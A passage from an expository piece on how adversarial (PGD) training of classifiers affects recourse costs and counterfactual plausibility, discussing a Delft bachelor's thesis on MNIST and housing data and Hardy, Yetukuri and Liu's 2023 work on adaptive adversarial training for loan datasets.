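where each δ is the change that a person needs under that classifier. This limits how much more recourse can cost under the ordinary classifier. It doesn't prove that recourse costs more under the robust one.

Needing a larger change isn't always worse for the applicant. The refused applicant needed a smaller change to be approved by the original loan classifier than by the adversarially trained one, but the smaller change was mostly to her pets and the unused field, which would not have made her more likely to repay.

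Senthilkumar's 2024 bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, which Altmeyer co-supervised, compared the plausibility of counterfactuals as well as accuracy. It used small networks that classified MNIST digits and California housing data, trained with and without PGD. It measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to the 100 nearest real examples of its new class, so lower is better, but it used a different distance measure for each dataset. Two search methods generated the counterfactuals. One stopped just past the decision boundary, and the other continued until the gradient nearly vanished, to find an input typical of the class as the network had learned it.

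| Data and training budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary training | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, 0.05 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, 0.3 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

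On MNIST, robust training made both kinds of counterfactual more plausible and reduced accuracy only slightly. On the housing data, it improved the counterfactuals at the boundary but made the others worse, and the largest budget lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Senthilkumar suggests that a small change can alter the meaning of a table entry more easily than the meaning of an image. If so, a budget of 0.3 would include many label-changing counterfactuals. The results suggest that the conflict is more serious for loan forms than for digits, although the study used only one network design per dataset.

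Using a single budget for everyone is part of the problem. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, point out that if adversarial training fully succeeds at a budget ε, no refused person can get a favourable decision with a change smaller than ε, even if they only just miss the requirements. They therefore tested two methods that give each training example its own budget. One is MMA training, and the other raises an example's budget after a failed attack and lowers it after a successful one.

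On Adult and two credit datasets, recourse required smaller changes to the input with both methods than with ordinary adversarial training. With MMA training, the changes were about the same size as with no defence, and attacks succeeded less often. The counterfactuals were also closer to real examples of the favourable class than those from ordinary adversarial training. However, ordinary adversarial training was better at resisting attacks within its own perturbation budget.

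Hardy and colleagues call the MMA result unintuitive, and it is hard to explain if an attack and recourse are the same change. One possible reason is that they averaged the attack results over everyone in the test data but measured the cost of recourse only for people the classifier had refused. MMA training may have protected approved applicants from a wrongful refusal while leaving refused applicants as close to the decision boundary as before, in which case a refused applicant who lied could fool the bank just as easily. Reporting the attack results for refused applicants separately would show whether this happened.
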